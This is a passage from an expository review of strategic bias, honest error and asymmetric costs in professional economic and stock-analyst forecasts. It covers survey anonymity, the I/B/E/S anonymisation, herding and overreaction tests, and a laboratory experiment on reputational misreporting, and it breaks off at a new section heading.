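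The anonymous forecasts were more dispersed than the named ones. Marinovic and colleagues suggest that forecasters may exaggerate more in the anonymous survey, and say that this possibility needs more careful study. That would be odd, since an anonymous forecaster cannot gain the publicity that makes exaggeration worthwhile.

Herding in the named survey would explain the difference more naturally, because forecasters would spread out once they no longer had to stay near the consensus. Croushore gave this as one reason for withholding the names. But herding does not fit the *Business Week* data, where high forecasts tended to be too high and low ones too low, the opposite of the pattern herding produces.

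Carelessness could also spread the forecasts out, but to bring an honest panel's spread from 0.42 back up to 0.84, each forecaster would need to add a random error of about 0.73 points, which is larger than the honest disagreement itself. A few wild answers might do this in one survey round, but it is less plausible for a panel of professionals over many years.

The comparison may be too rough to provide strong evidence. The two panels contain different people, who may hold different views of how the economy works. They may also be forecasting different distances ahead, which matters because Patton and Timmermann, whom Marinovic and colleagues cite, found that forecasters disagree most at long horizons. A proper comparison would match forecasts of the same quantity, made at the same time and preferably by the same people.

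Overconfidence is another possible explanation, and Marinovic and colleagues concede that it could also explain their *Business Week* estimates. Overconfident forecasters would disagree widely in both surveys, which would explain why anonymity did not bring their forecasts closer together, but not why they disagreed more in the anonymous survey.

### The same number sent twice

Industry experts cited by Marinovic and colleagues say that forecasters often send an anonymous survey the forecast they have already prepared for publication, because preparing a second one would take work that the survey doesn't reward. Forecasters may also worry that the survey's editor will notice if the two forecasts differ. An economist who tells clients to expect 3.2 percent growth but tells the Philadelphia Fed to expect 3.0 percent has given the Fed evidence that the public forecast was not sincere.

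This habit makes strategic bias harder for the test to detect. In the contest example, the named forecast is 0.24 points higher than the honest one. If 60 percent of the panel send the named forecast to both surveys and the rest answer the anonymous survey honestly, the average gap between the surveys is only about 0.10 points. If everybody copies, the gap is zero, however much they exaggerate. So a large difference between named and anonymous forecasts would be good evidence of strategic bias, but a small one would be only weak evidence against it.

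Copying is also hard to reconcile with the idea that anonymity explains Stark's result. A founder who sent the same bold forecast to both surveys would look equally bold in both. Anonymity could explain the difference only if founders went to the trouble of writing a second, more cautious forecast for the anonymous survey.

Researchers could find out how common copying is, because the membership of the Philadelphia panel is now available to them. Marinovic and colleagues propose checking whether individual forecasts in the anonymous survey match forecasts that panel members published elsewhere. If two economists had a one in ten chance of giving the same figure for any one quantity, their chance of agreeing on five unrelated quantities would be one in 100,000, so a match on all five would almost certainly mean that one person made both sets. Chance matches are more common than that in practice,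 because forecasts of growth, inflation and unemployment are related. Marinovic and colleagues also suggest pooling all the forecasters who appear in both surveys in a single regression, to test whether they are honest in the anonymous survey and strategic in the named one.

The matching exercise would also show how weak the anonymity is. A forecaster who submits her published numbers to the survey can be identified by them, and anyone who links her to her ID number can then see her whole survey record. Even without a match, the survey's staff know who she is. Forecasters typically stay on the panel if their long-run accuracy is satisfactory, so a few people still compare her forecasts with outcomes, though one bad year matters less to them than to a newspaper.

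A forecaster known only by a pen name or an ID number can still have a reputation to protect. Dyer and Kim (2021), in *Anonymous Equity Research*, studied websites where contributors may publish stock research without giving their names. Share prices reacted less to anonymous research than to signed research, but this discount faded as authors built a reputation for good reports and as monitoring of contributors increased. Members of the Philadelphia panel have less to gain from such a reputation, since clients can't hire a forecaster they know only by an ID number.

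### When Thomson Reuters hid the analysts

Evidence from stock analysts is closer to an experiment, because some of them had their names removed from their forecasts partway through their careers. Thomson Reuters, which ran the I/B/E/S database, made the earnings forecasts of 88 brokerages anonymous on Eikon, its information service for investors. *Anonymous Forecasts*, a study by Lin with Qiang Cheng, Tian Deng and Sterling Huang, compared these analysts with others whose names stayed on their forecasts. After the switch, the anonymous analysts became less optimistic and more accurate relative to the named ones.

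The effect was stronger among analysts whom investors could not easily identify from other sources, which is evidence that anonymity made the difference. If the 88 brokerages had only been improving their research at the time, it should not have mattered whether outsiders could work out who wrote it.

Lin concluded that anonymous analysts faced less pressure from their brokerages to please corporate clients. The fall in optimism fits this explanation well, but an analyst's boss still knows who wrote the forecast, so the brokerage could go on rewarding optimism. The explanation also doesn't fit the finding that the effect was stronger where the brokerage had no existing banking relationship with the company, since pressure to please a client should be weakest there.

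Lin's explanation can still fit these facts, because flattery helps a brokerage only if the company notices it. A bank can show its research directly to an existing client, so hiding the bank's name on Eikon changes little. A brokerage still hoping to win the company's business may depend more on what managers see on Eikon. If they cannot tell which brokerage was optimistic, the optimism does not help it win their business, and the analyst may as well be accurate.

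Later work on the same project explains the results quite differently. Cheng (2023), in *Analyst Visibility and Earnings Forecasts Quality*, again reported that anonymous forecasts became significantly more accurate, but did not repeat the finding about optimism. The anonymous analysts also broadened the range of their forecasts, and issued bolder stock recommendations and price targets. Cheng reads this as support for a "visibility-enhancing hypothesis". Having lost some of the attention they used to get, the analysts presumably worked harder to win it back. (The study is to appear under this title in the *Review of Accounting Studies*, according to Lin (2026).)

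If Lin's first account is right, anonymity removed a reason to distort forecasts. If Cheng's is right, the analysts wanted attention as much as before and looked for it elsewhere. The bolder recommendations don't show which is right, because we would expect them from analysts seeking attention, but analysts who no longer had to please anyone might also become bolder. Optimism is better evidence, because relief from pressure should make anonymous forecasts less optimistic, while seeking attention elsewhere gives no obvious reason for that change.

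### Who chose to be anonymous, and when

*Selective Information Channels for Investment Research* (2018) reports that brokerages negotiate their own contracts with Thomson Reuters. In these contracts, a brokerage can specify whether users may identify its analysts, which clients may see its forecasts and how soon. Because anonymity was chosen rather than randomly assigned, brokerages that chose it may have been changing other things at the same time.

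Brokerages had a commercial reason to hide their analysts' names in the I/B/E/S database. Thomson Reuters also sold access to full research reports, and paid large brokerages several million dollars a year for supplying them. In a sample of 140 companies from 2000 to 2011, the forecasts in these reports were less biased and more accurate than those in I/B/E/S, which was cheaper. A brokerage might hide names in I/B/E/S to make investors more willing to pay for the full reports. But it would then have little reason to improve its I/B/E/S forecasts, so this motive does not easily explain why those forecasts got better.

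The dates are a bigger problem. According to an October 2018 notice, the 88 brokerages and their analysts had become anonymous in the main I/B/E/S research file. Law (2023), in *Good-Bye I/B/E/S (or Not?)*, found that the change had begun in January 2017 and had spread beyond those 88 brokerages. A study that relied on the notice would count some anonymous forecasts as named. If a tenth of the affected brokerages' earlier forecasts were already anonymous, the measured effect would be a tenth too small. This error makes the effect of anonymity harder to find, so it cannot easily explain why Lin found one.

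Law reports that by August 2021, 21 percent of annual earnings forecasts for companies outside the United States had anonymous analyst IDs, compared with 1 percent for American companies. This matters because forecasts for European companies seem to have improved after MiFID II changed how investors pay for research in January 2018. Comparing anonymous analysts with named ones removes the effect of that rule only if it affected both groups equally. It may not have, because the brokerages most exposed to the rule also had the strongest reason to stop giving their research away. The best evidence against this explanation is that the effect was stronger among analysts who were hard to identify, since the effect of a payment rule should not depend on how easily an analyst can be identified.

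Anonymity also makes the data harder to use, because a researcher who cannot identify an analyst cannot compare that analyst's forecasts before and after the switch. Law recovered about 56 percent of the missing identities by matching forecasts to a separate file of stock recommendations, which the change had barely affected. A determined investor could also have traced these analysts, so a study that relied on them would probably understate the effect of full anonymity.

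Law found changed analyst IDs on under 3 percent of forecasts, and nearly all of those were anonymous forecasts whose original IDs had been restored. This resolved a worry raised by an earlier claim that 31 percent of analyst IDs had been reassigned, which would have made it impossible to follow any analyst's career with confidence.

### Motives that need no name

Hiding names works best against rewards that depend on being recognised, such as a newspaper profile or a favour from a manager. It does little to stop a forecaster who wants to move the published average. In a panel of 40, a forecaster who adds 2 points to her answer raises the average by 0.05 points whether or not anyone knows who she is. Anonymity could make this kind of bias worse, because the embarrassment of a public record of errors might restrain her if she were named. The same applies to an AI researcher who wants a survey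 to report a higher or lower risk of catastrophe.

Survey organisers can limit the effect of strategic forecasts by publishing the median. Once a forecast is above the median, raising it further does not change the median, although a large enough group could still shift it together. Keeping an ID number for each forecaster makes anonymity less complete, but it lets anyone detect a persistent bias, such as one panelist being 2 points too high for ten years.

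Overconfident forecasters would give the same answers whether named or anonymous. If the forecaster in the example believes that her signal is twice as precise as it is, she gives it a weight of two thirds and sincerely expects growth of 3.33 percent. That is slightly further from the prior than the 3.24 percent she would publish to win a contest. Overconfidence would therefore produce the same exaggeration in a named and an anonymous survey, but so would copying, and only matched forecasts from the same people could begin to separate the two.

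Of anonymity's drawbacks, the loss of effort is the easiest for organisers to address. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021), which concerns websites that score and reward predictions, recommends concealing who won. Forecasters who can advertise a place in the top few have a reason to distort their predictions to get one, even if the site pays them for accuracy. But winners who cannot advertise lose part of their reward, so the organiser might have to pay them more money to make up for it. The organiser would need to know whom to pay, so the forecasters would be anonymous only to the public.

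## Telling strategy from unequal costs and honest error

Forecasts could be too high every year even if the forecasters answered anonymously and only wanted to do their jobs well. Some may work for firms that a shortage would hurt more than a surplus, and others may just be wrong. Economists usually have only the published forecasts and the outcomes, so they look for error patterns that one cause would produce and another would not.

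### When the best forecast is too high

Suppose forecasting too low costs a firm three times as much as forecasting too high by the same amount. If its economist raises her forecast slightly, the firm saves three dollars whenever the outcome is above the forecast and loses one dollar whenever it is below. She should therefore raise it to the 75th percentile of her beliefs, where the outcome is three times as likely to fall below the forecast as above it. If she expects growth of 2 percent with a standard deviation of 1, her best forecast is about 2.67 percent.

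Her forecasts will be 0.67 points too high on average, and too high in three years out of four. She has made no mistake and doesn't want to mislead anyone. But a partisan forecaster who adds 0.67 points to please a client would have the same record, so readers can't tell from the average bias which of them is honest.

Changes in uncertainty could help distinguish strategy from unequal costs, because the economist's safety margin is always about 0.67 times the standard deviation. She would add 0.34 points before a calm year with a standard deviation of 0.5, and 1.35 points before a turbulent year with a standard deviation of 2. A forecaster who adds the same amount every year to please a client would not follow this pattern. But the test is weak, because partisans may also exaggerate more when uncertainty is high and they are harder to contradict.

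### Working back from errors to costs

Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005), in *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality under Flexible Loss*, reverse this calculation by using the forecasts and errors to work out what unequal costs would make the forecasts sensible. If costs rise in proportion to the size of the miss and outcomes land below the forecasts 75 percent of the time, the implied cost of forecasting too low is three times that of forecasting too high by the same amount.

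Finding a ratio that fits the forecasts proves little by itself, since a researcher can nearly always find one. The test is whether the same ratio fits whatever the forecaster knew at the time. If outcomes fall below the forecasts 75 percent of the time after both good and bad news, three to one still fits. If they fall below 90 percent of the time after good news and 60 percent after bad, the implied ratios are nine to one after good news and 1.5 to one after bad. No fixed ratio fits both, so the forecaster must also have misused the news.

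Elliott and colleagues applied the method to International Monetary Fund and OECD forecasts of G7 countries' budget deficits, and found that allowing for unequal costs could change whether the forecasts were judged rational. In *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (2008), they studied economists' forecasts of nominal output growth in the Survey of Professional Forecasters and concluded that earlier researchers may have rejected rationality largely because they had assumed equal costs. Clements (2022), in *Forecaster efficiency, accuracy and disagreement*, similarly warns that failing a standard efficiency test suggests irrationality only if the forecaster has equal costs and no strategic motive.

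A fitted cost ratio does not show who bears the cost. The planner above forecasts high because a shortage would hurt her firm. A stock analyst might forecast just as high because a company's managers punish low forecasts three times as severely as high ones. Both publish the 75th percentile of their beliefs, so the method assigns both a ratio of three to one. Marinovic and colleagues present their model of strategic motives as one possible source of unequal costs. An economist who attributes a bias to unequal costs may therefore have measured a strategic motive without recognising it.

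If nobody else could see their numbers, the planner would still write down 2.67 percent, because her firm would still need protection against a shortage, but the analyst would write down 2.0 percent.

Researchers can't see private notes like these, but participants in the Survey of Professional Forecasters give probabilities for different outcomes as well as a single number. Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2009), in *Comparing the Point Predictions and Subjective Probability Distributions of Professional Forecasters*, checked whether the two agree. Most of the single numbers were close to the centre of the same person's probabilities, and the rest tended to be more optimistic about the economy than those probabilities. A mistaken view of the economy should affect both answers, so it doesn't explain this gap. Unequal costs could explain it, and so could economists copying their employer's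 forecast into the survey and then filling in the probabilities themselves.

### Testing for herding and exaggeration

Two common tests check whether forecasters stay too close to the consensus or stray too far from it. The first compares each forecaster's error with his or her distance from the consensus. If forecasts above the consensus are usually too high and those below it too low, forecasters are exaggerating. The opposite pattern indicates herding. Chen and Jiang show that the average error per point of distance is

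1 − (efficient weight on private information / actual weight)

In the earlier example, where the consensus was 2 percent, the contest forecaster expected 3.0 percent but published 3.24. Her forecast was 0.24 points too high and 1.24 points above the consensus, so her slope was 0.24/1.24, or about 0.19. The herding forecaster also expected 3.0 percent but published 2.5, which was 0.5 points too low and 0.5 points above the consensus, so her slope was −1.

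The second test, which Rülke and Tillmann used on the Fed's committee, counts how often the outcome lands on the consensus side of the forecast. This happens about 63 percent of the time for the contest forecaster at 3.24 percent, compared with half the time for an honest forecaster. Counting is less precise than measuring, but it prevents a few extreme forecasts or outcomes from dominating the result.

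A surprise that affects everybody can still look like exaggeration. Suppose a few very low forecasts pull down the average, leaving most of the panel above the consensus, and an unexpected recession makes every forecast too high. Everyone above the consensus will have overshot, so most of the panel will seem to have exaggerated. Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006), in *Who Herds?*, avoid this mistake by calculating the frequency separately for forecasts above and below the consensus and averaging the two. In the recession, the frequencies are 100 percent and zero, so the average is 50 percent, the figure expected from unbiased forecasts. With this correction, they found that stock analysts exaggerate.

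Chen and Jiang reached the same overall conclusion using 1.37 million quarterly earnings forecasts by 5,306 American analysts from 1985 to 2001:

| Forecasts | Slope | Actual weight relative to the efficient weight | Outcome on the consensus side |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.19 | 23% higher | 50.6% |
| Above the consensus | 0.75 | four times as high | 67.4% |
| Below the consensus | −0.14 | 12% lower | 41.2% |

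Analysts gave far too much weight to private information when it was favourable and slightly too little when it was unfavourable. The overall frequency of 50.6 percent is close to the 50 percent expected from honest forecasts because most forecasts were below the consensus. Bernhardt and colleagues' method, which averages the two groups' frequencies equally, gives about 54 percent.

Simple optimism would also make high forecasts overshoot more often than low ones, but adding 13 cents to every forecast would raise all the errors equally and leave the slopes unchanged. Chen and Jiang found a constant of about 13 cents a share in both groups, in addition to the difference in slopes.

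Neither test can distinguish overconfidence from strategy. Ehrbeck and Waldmann (1996), in *Why Are Professional Forecasters Biased?*, tried to separate them by modelling weak forecasters who imitate strong ones. In this model, if strong forecasters make large revisions because their information is good, a weak forecaster who wants to look strong will revise too much. But in their data on Treasury bill rates, the forecasters who made the largest revisions were the least accurate, so someone imitating the best would have revised cautiously. The panel revised too much, which counts against imitation and in favour of honest error. As Laster and colleagues objected, however, this is weaker evidence on whether forecasters were seeking publicity.

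### Do analysts know they are exaggerating?

To separate strategy from overconfidence, Chen and Jiang examined which analysts exaggerate most. They scored ability by how often an analyst's forecast was on the same side of the consensus as the profit the company later reported. Exaggerating does not change this score, because it moves a forecast further from the consensus on the same side. They also calculated each analyst's track record, which is this score as it stood when the analyst made each forecast.

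An overconfident analyst might mistake luck for skill, so analysts whose track records are better than their ability should exaggerate more. A strategic analyst might also exaggerate more after a lucky run, because a good record attracts attention and makes a bold forecast more profitable. Ability can help separate the two explanations. Chen and Jiang argue that if analysts don't know how good they are, those with the same record should exaggerate equally, whatever their ability. They found instead that less able analysts exaggerated more, and concluded that weak analysts know they are weak and gamble on standing out.

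Weak analysts might also give their signals too much weight through honest error. This would happen if all analysts thought they had average ability and so gave their signals about the same weight. Chen and Jiang answer that able analysts' forecasts would then be closer to the consensus than weak analysts' forecasts, because accurate signals scatter less, but they were further from it.

That rules out complete ignorance but not partial ignorance. Suppose the efficient weights are 0.2 for a weak analyst and 0.5 for an able one. The able analyst uses her efficient weight, but the weak analyst slightly overrates himself and uses 0.3, so he exaggerates by 50 percent. Her forecasts would still typically be about 5 percent farther from the consensus than his. Both of Chen and Jiang's findings would then appear without any strategy.

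Chen and Jiang's evidence on rewards is harder to explain by honest error. Analysts exaggerated good news more when the stock was heavily traded and could therefore bring their firms more commissions. They also did so when their employer won underwriting business from the company within the next two years, although past business made no significant difference. The company may have chosen the bank because its analyst was sincerely enthusiastic, so Chen and Jiang tried to allow for this by predicting future deals from characteristics of the bank and the company. The effect remained but was only marginally significant.

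Timing points the same way. For favourable forecasts made two years before the earnings announcement, the profit landed on the consensus side about 80 percent of the time. A month before it, this had fallen to about 50 percent. An analyst who fears embarrassment has more to lose when everyone will check the forecast within weeks. (It may also be easier to deceive oneself about a distant quarter than about one that is already over.)

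### What the *Business Week* forecasts can support

Marinovic and colleagues estimated from *Business Week* growth forecasts for 1972 to 2004 that economists gave private information a weight of 0.27 when 0.13 would have been efficient, and cared almost entirely about winning. The estimates rest on only three quantities: how much growth varied, how much forecasts varied and how closely the two moved together. If the forecasts had been honest, each extra point of forecast growth should have come with one extra point of actual growth. It came with only about half a point, which counts as exaggeration in their model.

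Overconfidence could produce the same numbers. Forecasters who sincerely overestimated the precision of their signals by a factor of about 2.4 would also choose a weight of 0.27.

Honest forecasters could also appear to exaggerate if they start with different views. In the earlier example, honest forecasts have a variance of 0.50, and each extra point of forecast comes with one extra point of growth. If the forecasters' starting views differ with a standard deviation of half a point, and each forecaster gives her starting view half the weight, the variance of the forecasts rises to about 0.56. Their covariance with growth does not change, so each extra point of forecast comes with only 0.89 points of growth.

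Clements followed 50 members of the Survey of Professional Forecasters between 1990 and 2017 and corrected each person's forecasts using only that person's past errors. If habitual outsiders had merely been exaggerating, the correction should have moved them back towards their colleagues. After the correction, forecasters still differed persistently in how far they strayed from the consensus, but most of the evidence for persistent differences in accuracy disappeared. Much of the disagreement among these economists therefore probably reflects different models of the economy or different starting views.

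The *Business Week* sample also contains only 33 yearly outcomes for its 1,318 forecasts. When the whole panel misses a recession, dozens of forecasts are wrong for the same reason, so a few unlucky years could account for much of the apparent exaggeration. Marinovic and colleagues acknowledge that their significance tests treat the observations as independent.

Another problem is that the model assumes the public begins every year with the same expectation of growth. If the whole panel becomes gloomier because a downturn is already in the news, the model treats this as private information. The estimates imply that forecasts for a single year should have a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, but the actual standard deviation averaged 0.84, so much of the supposed private information was probably forecasters changing their minds together. Forecasters may still have exaggerated, but the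 estimate that they gave private information twice the efficient weight is not reliable.

### The dispute over overreaction

More recent work uses the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which lets economists follow the same person's forecasts from quarter to quarter. *Over-reaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, working paper 2018, journal article 2020) compares each revision with the error that followed. If a forecaster has just raised her growth forecast from 2 to 3 percent, the new forecast should be no more likely to be too high than too low. If her forecast is usually too high after raising it, she has overreacted to the news.

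They studied 20 series of forecasts from this survey and from a named *Blue Chip* survey. Individual forecasters overreacted in 14 of them, and the overreaction was statistically significant in nine. In the anonymous survey, for each point that forecasters raised their forecasts of real output growth, they overshot by 0.23 points. However, forecasters revised too little for unemployment and the three-month Treasury bill rate.

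The consensus usually changed too little, even when individuals changed their forecasts too much. This can happen if each forecaster overreacts to her own information but does not react to information that only her colleagues have. The average then reflects only part of what the group knows. A researcher who looked only at the consensus could mistake overreacting forecasters for underreacting ones.

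Bordalo and colleagues attribute the overreaction to honest error. In their theory, people exaggerate the chances of whatever recent news has made more likely. They also considered unequal costs, which could make forecasters appear to overreact if uncertainty varied over time. A forecaster who feared being too high would forecast low by a wide margin in uncertain times and by a narrower one in calm times. As uncertainty fell, she would raise her forecast while her tendency to forecast too low shrank. But such a forecaster would also be too low on average, and the average errors were close to zero for most series. The exception was interest rates, whose decades-long fall surprised nearly everyone.

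Broer and Kohlhas, in *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior*, argue for a different honest error, overconfidence. They found that inflation forecasters overreacted to some public information, such as the previous consensus and recent inflation, but underreacted to other public information, such as unemployment and the exchange rate. A general tendency to overreact does not explain this mixture, and they argue that a contest does not either. A forecaster trying to win a contest gives her private signal too much weight but still combines public information efficiently, so her errors should be unrelated to that information.

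Their explanation is that forecasters overrate their own information and also think it is better than everyone else's. A forecaster who underrates her colleagues will see the consensus as unreliable and give it too little weight. But she will also think her colleagues barely respond to news, so if their average forecast rises by 0.2 points, she may conclude that something important has happened and overreact. Either effect can be larger.

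They have some direct evidence of overconfidence. Forecasters' probabilities for inflation imply ranges that should contain the outcome 95 percent of the time, but the ranges contained it only 72 to 85 percent of the time, depending on the method. They were therefore roughly a quarter to a half too narrow. The evidence that people believe their own information is better than other people's comes from a survey of company managers in New Zealand, who may not think like professional economists.

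### A direct test for standing out

In *Biased Surveys*, Gemmi and Valchev (2023) argue that the overreaction is strategic. In their model, forecasters want to be accurate but also far from the average forecast. The average reflects the public information that everyone has, while errors in private information mostly cancel out, so the best way to stand out is to give private information extra weight and public information less.

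Suppose the prior, a new public signal and a private signal are equally precise, so an honest forecaster weights each by a third. If the reward for squared distance from the average forecast is half the penalty for squared error, she gives the private signal a weight of 50 percent and the other two 25 percent each. She overreacts to the new information as a whole, whose combined weight rises from 67 to 75 percent, but underreacts to the public signal, whose weight falls from 33 to 25 percent. As in the contest described earlier, the consensus becomes more accurate when everyone does this, and in this example its expected squared error falls by 44 percent.

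Gemmi and Valchev test for the difference between public and private information as follows:

1. They use the previous quarter's consensus as the public signal, because every forecaster can see it before submitting a new forecast.
2. For each forecaster, they measure how far that consensus was above or below her own previous forecast.
3. They measure how much she has revised her forecast since then.
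4. They estimate how the eventual outcome minus her new forecast depends on these two measurements together.

If a forecaster is honest and efficient, neither her latest revision nor the gap between the consensus and her previous forecast should predict her error. If she gives too much weight to private information, the outcome should be below her forecast after she revises upwards. If she gives too little weight to the consensus, the outcome should be above her forecast when the consensus was above her previous one.

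Gemmi and Valchev found underreaction to the consensus in all 15 series, and significant overreaction to the rest of forecasters' information in 12. Here are four of them, beside the same test on forecasts by the Federal Reserve's own staff:

| Forecast, three quarters ahead | Survey: per point of revision | Survey: per point of consensus gap | Fed staff: per point of revision | Fed staff: per point of consensus gap |
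|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal output | −0.54 | 0.75 | 0.18* | −0.03* |
| Real output | −0.34 | 0.57 | 0.24* | 0.22* |
| Consumer prices | −0.48 | 0.68 | −0.03* | 1.11 |
| Unemployment | 0.11* | 0.44 | 0.12* | −0.10* |

*Not statistically significant.

Suppose that last quarter a forecaster predicted 2 percent growth in nominal output, then saw a consensus of 3 percent and raised her forecast to 2.5 percent. Leaving constants aside, the expected outcome is her new forecast minus 0.27 points for her revision plus 0.75 points for the consensus gap. That comes to about 2.98 percent, so she should have moved almost all the way to the consensus.

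This is good evidence against a tendency to overreact to all news, but overconfident forecasters would also favor their own information over the consensus. Gemmi and Valchev accept this and offer two further tests to separate overconfidence from strategy.

The first is the comparison with the Fed's staff, who write their forecasts for internal use. The Fed publishes these only after five years, so the staff have little reason to stand out. They mostly showed neither bias, although government spending was an exception and they too underreacted to the consensus on consumer prices. If everybody overreacts by nature, the staff should have too. But the staff work as a team, and colleagues can talk an overconfident economist out of a bad forecast. There is also only one staff forecast for each variable and quarter, which makes the estimates less precise and a moderate bias easier to miss.

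For the second test, Gemmi and Valchev compared how forecasters reacted to the consensus and to another piece of public information, the latest published value of the variable. Forecasters underreacted more to the consensus, as expected if they were trying to make their forecasts differ from their colleagues'. But forecasters who thought their colleagues had poor information might do the same.

The two sides even disagree about whether forecasters overreact or underreact to the consensus. Broer and Kohlhas tested whether forecast errors depended on the level of the previous consensus. Gemmi and Valchev object that this ignores what the forecaster already believed, and that only the difference between the consensus and her previous forecast is news to her. When they tested this difference alone, they found underreaction in every series. That supports their case against a mixture of over- and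 underreaction, but they concede in conference slides that their basic model predicts no underreaction in this simpler test, and that they need forecasters with different priors to produce it.

The fitted model also explains only part of the main result. For nominal output, it predicts a consensus coefficient of 0.21, compared with 0.75 in the data. Gemmi and Valchev call this conservative, but the gap could equally mean that something other than strategy makes forecasters neglect the consensus.

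Careless reporting is one possible explanation. In many of the series, the two survey coefficients are similar in size and opposite in sign, so the error depends mainly on how far the new forecast is from the old consensus. A typing slip or an out-of-date spreadsheet adds to that distance without adding information, and so could produce both coefficients. Gemmi and Valchev found that their results held after strict removal of extreme forecasts, while the overall overreaction that Bordalo and colleagues had reported became much weaker. Removing extreme forecasts would not remove small slips. But to explain the whole result, small slips would have to account for more than half of the variation in distance from the old consensus in many series, which seems like more error than professionals would make.

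Because the survey is anonymous, Gemmi and Valchev's argument depends on forecasters reusing the numbers they have already published. As evidence, they cite responses from forecasters in the European Central Bank's own survey. More than 90 percent in 2008 and more than 80 percent in 2013 said they submitted their latest available forecast instead of preparing a new one.

In Gemmi and Valchev's model, forecasters' actual beliefs about real output growth are less than half as dispersed as their published forecasts. This estimate assumes that all the excess weight forecasters put on private information is strategic. If overconfidence causes some of it, their beliefs differ more than the model implies.

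### Clinging to a failed call

How forecasters respond when a bold forecast fails may also help separate strategy from error. In *Do Sell-Side Stock Analysts Exhibit Escalation of Commitment?* (2011), Beshears and Milkman found that analysts who had made quarterly earnings forecasts far from the consensus, and had been wrong, then adjusted their full-year forecasts less than analysts who had been near the consensus.

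Suppose most analysts expect a company to earn $2.00 a share this quarter and $8.00 this year, while one expects $2.20 and $8.80. The company reports $1.90. The others might cut their annual forecasts by 20 cents, while the outlier cuts hers by only 10.

Beshears and Milkman found that standing by an extreme forecast after a bad quarter made analysts less accurate on average, so the analysts do not seem to have had better information showing that the quarter was a fluke. Beshears and Milkman also looked for financial rewards for standing by an extreme forecast and found no sign of them. Honest error is therefore a more likely explanation, since people often become more committed to a decision after it has gone badly.

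Strategy hasn't been ruled out, because an analyst may care about rewards that career records don't capture, such as a loyal following among clients. Prendergast and Stole's model also predicts that people will stick to old positions to avoid admitting that their earlier information was poor. Researchers could learn more by checking whether a successor who takes over the analyst's companies and has no past forecast to defend abandons the failed view.

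### Observations that separate the explanations

The size and direction of errors usually fit more than one explanation. Economists can learn more by comparing two answers from the same person, such as a stock analyst's glowing recommendation and cautious earnings forecast. They can also observe what happens when only the reward changes, as when the American settlement cut the link between research pay and banking. The table shows the pattern each explanation would produce if it were the only cause.

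| Observation | Strategic bias | Unequal costs of error | Honest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A forecaster's single number differs from the centre of her own stated probabilities | Likely if only the single number brings a reward | Likely, with a larger gap when she is less certain | Unlikely, since the mistake should affect both |
| An analyst rates a stock highly but forecasts low earnings, and does so more often when there is more to gain | Likely | Unlikely, unless users of the two face different costs | Unlikely |
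| The reward for a forecast changes, but the information and the users' needs stay the same | The forecast changes | No change | No change |
| The users' costs change, but the forecaster's reward stays the same | No change | The forecast changes | No change |
| The forecaster writes a number that nobody else will see | The bias disappears | The bias remains if she will act on the number herself | The bias remains |
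| Her 95 percent ranges contain far fewer than 95 percent of outcomes | Possible if narrow ranges impress clients | Unlikely | Likely if she is overconfident |
| She sees a clear record of her own past errors | No change while the reward lasts | No change | The bias shrinks if she learns from it |

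## Experiments on forecasters' incentives

Published forecasts and outcomes don't show what the forecasters believed. An experimenter can give forecasters their information and calculate the honest forecast from it, or can change the incentives of randomly chosen people and compare them with everyone else.

### Balls with hidden cores

Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022), in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, recreated the reputational motive in the laboratory. In each round, a computer picked one of two urns at random and drew a ball from it. Every ball had a shell and a hidden core, each either blue or orange. In the informative urn, the shell and core always matched. In the uninformative urn, the shell's colour was unrelated to the core's. A participant playing the reporter saw the shell, but not the urn, and told an evaluator the shell's colour. The evaluator then saw the core and estimated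 the chance that the ball had come from the informative urn. The reporter earned that percentage of one euro, so her pay depended only on looking well informed.

Most cores were blue, so an orange shell was the awkward signal, like the recession signal in the earlier example. Before seeing the shell, reporters chose whether to report its true colour or say "blue" whatever they saw.

If the evaluator trusts the reporter, a report that matches the core earns her 67 cents, and one that doesn't earns nothing. When six cores in ten are blue, a reporter who sees an orange shell should put the probability of an orange core at 67 percent. Saying "orange" earns her 44 cents on average and saying "blue" earns 22, so she earns more by reporting honestly. When eight cores in ten are blue, the core is more likely to be blue even if the shell is orange, so saying "blue" earns her 38 cents on average and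 saying "orange" earns 29.

Honesty can therefore be an equilibrium with six blue cores but not with eight. Even with six it is fragile, because an evaluator who thinks reporters always say "blue" will learn nothing from that report and rate it at 50 percent. The reporter then earns 50 cents for saying "blue" but only 44 for telling the truth.

Forty-seven reporters and 47 evaluators each played 64 rounds. The table covers the later rounds, after participants had practised both versions. The "correct" ratings are those an evaluator would give if they knew how often reporters actually told the truth.

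| | Six of ten cores blue | Eight of ten cores blue |
|---|---|---|
| Reporters choosing honesty | 49% | 37% |
| Rating after "blue" proved right | 54% (correct: 57%) | 56% (correct: 55%) |
| Rating after "blue" proved wrong | 35% (correct: 40%) | 30% (correct: 44%) |

As the theory predicts, reporters were more honest when the outcome was more uncertain. In an earlier version of the paper, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2018) highlighted two results that standard theory did not predict. About a third of reports were honest even when honesty was not in the reporter's interest, and evaluators reacted too strongly to whether a report proved accurate.

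Some reporters seem to have told the truth when it was unprofitable because they dislike lying. About 30 percent mostly told the truth in both versions, while 41 percent mostly misreported in both. Only 15 percent switched as the theory predicts, telling the truth with six blue cores and misreporting with eight.

The last row of the table shows the evaluators' mistake most clearly. When reporters often say "blue" regardless of their information, a wrong "blue" is weak evidence that their information was bad. Evaluators should therefore have been more lenient when there were eight blue cores, but they were harsher. Meloso and colleagues suggest that evaluators took accuracy as a sign of honesty. The mistake reduced the gain from misreporting but did not eliminate it.

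The 2022 version focuses more on why half the reporters misreported even with six blue cores. Low stakes may partly explain this, since honesty earned reporters only about one cent more per round, given how evaluators actually behaved.

Computerised evaluators help to test this. When Meloso and colleagues programmed evaluators to treat every report as honest, honesty with six blue cores was worth about ten cents a round, and the share of reporters choosing it rose by 17 percentage points. With eight blue cores, this made no significant difference, as expected. Other computers started with no assumption about reporters' honesty and learned from experience. Reporters treated these much as they treated people, probably because their early reports mixed truth and misreporting, which gave the computers little basis for treating reports as honest.

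### Telling professionals where they stand

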